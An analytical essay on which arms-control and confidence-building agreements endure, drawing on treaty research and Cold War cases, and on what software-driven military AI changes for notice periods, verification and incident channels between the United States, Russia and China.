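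In 2000, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treated legal force as a matter of degree. Agreements vary in how binding and precise they are, and in how much power they give a third party, such as a court, to interpret them. Abbott and Snidal expected states to want hard law where cheating is tempting and harmful to the victim, and softer law where the future is uncertain or national sovereignty is at stake. Military AI meets both descriptions, so their theory explains why governments disagree about a treaty better than it predicts which side will prevail.

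The legal scholar Andrew Guzman asks why governments that distrust each other choose forms of agreement that make their promises harder to believe. One answer is that states are more willing to join agreements they can leave. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. The typical agreement had an end date, as did more than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70% of the sample let members withdraw and 19% had escape clauses, which let members set obligations aside in specified circumstances. Only 13 agreements had no end date, no withdrawal clause and no escape clause.

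A made-up example shows why a state might insist on a withdrawal clause. Suppose a navy would gain 10 a year for ten years from an agreement on patrol boats, but there is a 30% chance that conditions change just after signing and it loses 30 a year instead. If the navy can never leave, its expected gain is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, and it will not sign. If it can leave on six months' notice, it loses only 15 in the bad case, and its expected gain is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 15 = 65.5. The notice period protects the other state, which would otherwise learn of the withdrawal only when the boats began to act differently.

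End dates seem to speed up negotiations as well. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), which also used a random sample, found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. Negotiators probably bargain harder over terms they expect to be permanent.

These findings describe how states write agreements, so they are weaker evidence of how long agreements last. A sample of registered treaties also leaves out failed talks and informal promises such as the 2024 statement on nuclear decisions. Koremenos (2011) knew of no systematic test of the leading ideas about informal cooperation.

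The agreements that lasted set up contact or govern conduct. Those that ended capped forces or let foreigners inspect them, so a government had more to gain by leaving. Whether an agreement is legally binding does not separate the two groups. The hotline, the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the risk reduction centers all rest on agreements that bind in international law, although American presidents concluded them without a Senate vote, and they have outlasted arms limits that the Senate approved.

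### Conditions that recur

Six conditions turn up repeatedly in agreements that lasted. None of them is reliable alone, and each has at least one awkward case.

An instrument lasts only if both sides keep benefiting from it. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Those announcements protect Russia too. The end of New START is harder to explain. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Trump told a reporter that Putin's offer to keep the treaty's limits for another year "sounds like a good idea to me", and in February 2026 the Kremlin said both sides wanted talks soon. The treaty lapsed anyway. Washington's interest had shifted toward China, and the treaty allowed no second extension, so it expired without either side having to withdraw.

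A narrow subject also helps. The 1988 agreement covers one kind of event, so other disputes seldom affect it. But narrow membership can weaken a treaty even when its subject is narrow. The INF Treaty banned one class of missile but bound only the United States and the successors of the Soviet Union, while China deployed thousands of land-based missiles of that class. Two countries can agree on rules for encounters between their ships without involving anyone else, but a cap on a weapon is hard to sustain when a third power is free to build it.

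Regular meetings of working officers kept the Incidents at Sea Agreement functioning. Diplomats also met for years in the CFE Treaty's consultative group in Vienna, but they could not save the treaty. NATO governments would not ratify the updated version until Russia withdrew its forces from separatist territories in Georgia and Moldova, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Formally Quits Post-Cold War Arms Treaty With Europe* (2023). Officers can resolve a dispute over a dangerous manoeuvre or a late notice, but they have no authority to withdraw an army from Moldova.

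States usually want to see the other side keep its part of an agreement. Washington and Moscow could observe SALT II without ratifying it partly because satellites counted missile silos. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) attributes Ukraine's decision to a lack of reciprocity, since Russia never joined the convention and has used mines against Ukraine. Lebanon, however, joined the mine ban on 1 May 2026, during a war, although neither Israel nor Syria is a member, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Mines and other explosive remnants killed at least 167 people in Lebanon between 2015 and 2024, so the government had a reason to give up mines whatever its neighbours did. Rules for testing one's own software resemble Lebanon's case because they can benefit a state whatever its rivals do, whereas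 a promise to hold fire is closer to Ukraine's because it depends more on reciprocity.

An arrangement also needs a bureaucracy that keeps running it when leaders change. The risk reduction centers have had one since 1987, whereas the working groups under the American declaration of 2023 did not survive a change of president. Officials can keep an arrangement going while leaders ignore it, but they can't overrule a president who wants to end it. The Open Skies Treaty had 34 members, and the US Air Force had special aircraft for it. Allies and President-elect Biden wanted the United States to stay (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*), but it left less than three weeks after Trump lost the election. Biden then chose not to rejoin, and Russia left too (Rammer, 2021, *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*).

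The last condition is that terms can change with circumstances, and the CFE Treaty shows what happens when they don't. It balanced NATO against the Warsaw Pact, which dissolved in 1991. The members signed an updated version in 1999, but it never came into force. When Russia left the treaty, it blamed the West for this, and Gavrilov (2023), in *Statement by Mr. Konstantin Gavrilov*, called the treaty "a relic of the past". NATO governments blamed the Russian troops. However, European states updated the Vienna Document several times and Russia still abandoned it.

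Shared interest seems to matter most, and the other conditions mainly help an agreement survive periods when that interest is weak. Governments' stated reasons for leaving cannot prove this, because the INF and CFE treaties require a departing state to declare that extraordinary events have put its "supreme interests" at risk, whatever its motive. Most of the cases also involve Washington and Moscow, and it is easy to find conditions that seem to explain a dozen outcomes that are already known. The list omits an agreed method for ranking risks because none of these agreements had one.

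### What AI changes

A notice period is useful when it takes a long time to build what the agreement forbids. In 2019 the Pentagon expected to need about 18 months after its first test to deploy a new land-based cruise missile, and at least five years for a ballistic one, so Russia had much more warning than the six months' notice. A navy that left an agreement on patrol boats could load new instructions the same day, so its rival would get only six months' warning. Destroying weapons was the most lasting effect of some treaties, but it has no equivalent for software, because an army that deletes a targeting program can restore it from a backup.

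According to War on the Rocks, great powers will probably resist constraints while nobody knows how much military advantage AI will bring. Koremenos's research suggests short agreements under such uncertainty, but a short term gives either side frequent chances to withhold renewal to extract concessions. Washington and Moscow extended New START in 2021 only two days before it would have expired, and it ended in 2026 because Washington stayed silent. The Incidents at Sea Agreement handles this better because it renews automatically every three years unless someone gives notice, so it continues even if a president does nothing.

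Software updates create a problem that missile treaties hardly had. Under New START, each missile carried its own identifying number, and a missile that Russia declared in 2011 was still the same missile years later. If a navy declared its patrol boats' software once a year and updated it every month, the declared version would be five or six updates old on an average day. Even an honest declaration would then mislead anyone who relied on it.

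States could avoid part of this by declaring how their boats behave instead of which version they run, and giving notice only of updates that change the behaviour. But an update can change a boat's behaviour by accident, and its owner would not know that a notice was due. To catch such changes, each side would need to rerun a fixed set of encounter tests after every update, and the other side would have to trust that it had.

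The newest American and Chinese understandings also depend heavily on Trump and Xi, who reached the Shenzhen understanding in conversation. Trump must leave office by January 2029. Talks on a wider commitment were also tied to the leaders' meetings. On 11 November 2026, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cited a report that the three powers were discussing joint restrictions on AI in nuclear arsenals ahead of their leaders' planned meeting in Shenzhen. The three do not seem to have announced any such restrictions since.

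Leaders can move much faster than ministries, and their promises sometimes outlast their time in office. Yeltsin took over and extended Gorbachev's 1991 promise to cut tactical nuclear weapons. The 2024 statement on nuclear decisions has also outlasted Biden's presidency, though it requires little of either government. An incident channel would be harder for a new president to keep going, because it needs officers who already know how to run it. If Washington and Beijing want the channel to last beyond Trump, they have about two years to give it staff, a regular schedule and routine messages to send.

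### The four instruments compared

The judgements below are rough, since each instrument includes arrangements that fared very differently.

| | Confidence-building measure | Transparency measure | Declaration | Binding treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to agree** | Months to a few years: the hotline took eight months after the Cuban crisis | Short: a state can publish alone, though exchanges with a rival take longer | Short: one meeting can be enough, because the wording can stay general | Long: one to six years for INF, CFE and New START, and over ten so far for autonomous weapons |
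| **Cost to the parties** | Low: some staff, equipment and embarrassment when reporting a mistake | Low for strategies, high for test results that an enemy could use | Low: only reputation is at stake, and vague wording protects it | High: states give up weapons or options and may have to admit inspectors |
| **What is restrained** | At most, conduct when forces meet: it caps no weapons | Nothing directly, though publicity may discourage careless testing | Whatever the state promises, so very little if the promise is vague | Weapons or their uses, but only for members |
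| **Checkability** | Good for ships' movements, poor for why software failed | Partial: outsiders can compare documents with audits, leaks and accidents | Poor, unless the promise concerns something visible, such as satellite tests | Good for missile silos, unsolved for software |
| **Ease of exit** | Very easy: a government can stop answering | Very easy: a government can stop publishing, and few may notice | Easy: a new leader can ignore it without giving notice | Harder: usually months of notice, though some states simply suspend |
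| **Record of survival** | Good between Washington and Moscow, where both gained; interrupted between Washington and Beijing | Mixed: the US autonomy directive dates from 2012, but Russia stopped sharing army data in 2023 | Uneven: SALT II's limits held for seven years, while the 2023 declaration's meetings stopped within two | Mixed: INF and CFE lasted 31 years and New START 15, and the mine ban still has 162 members |
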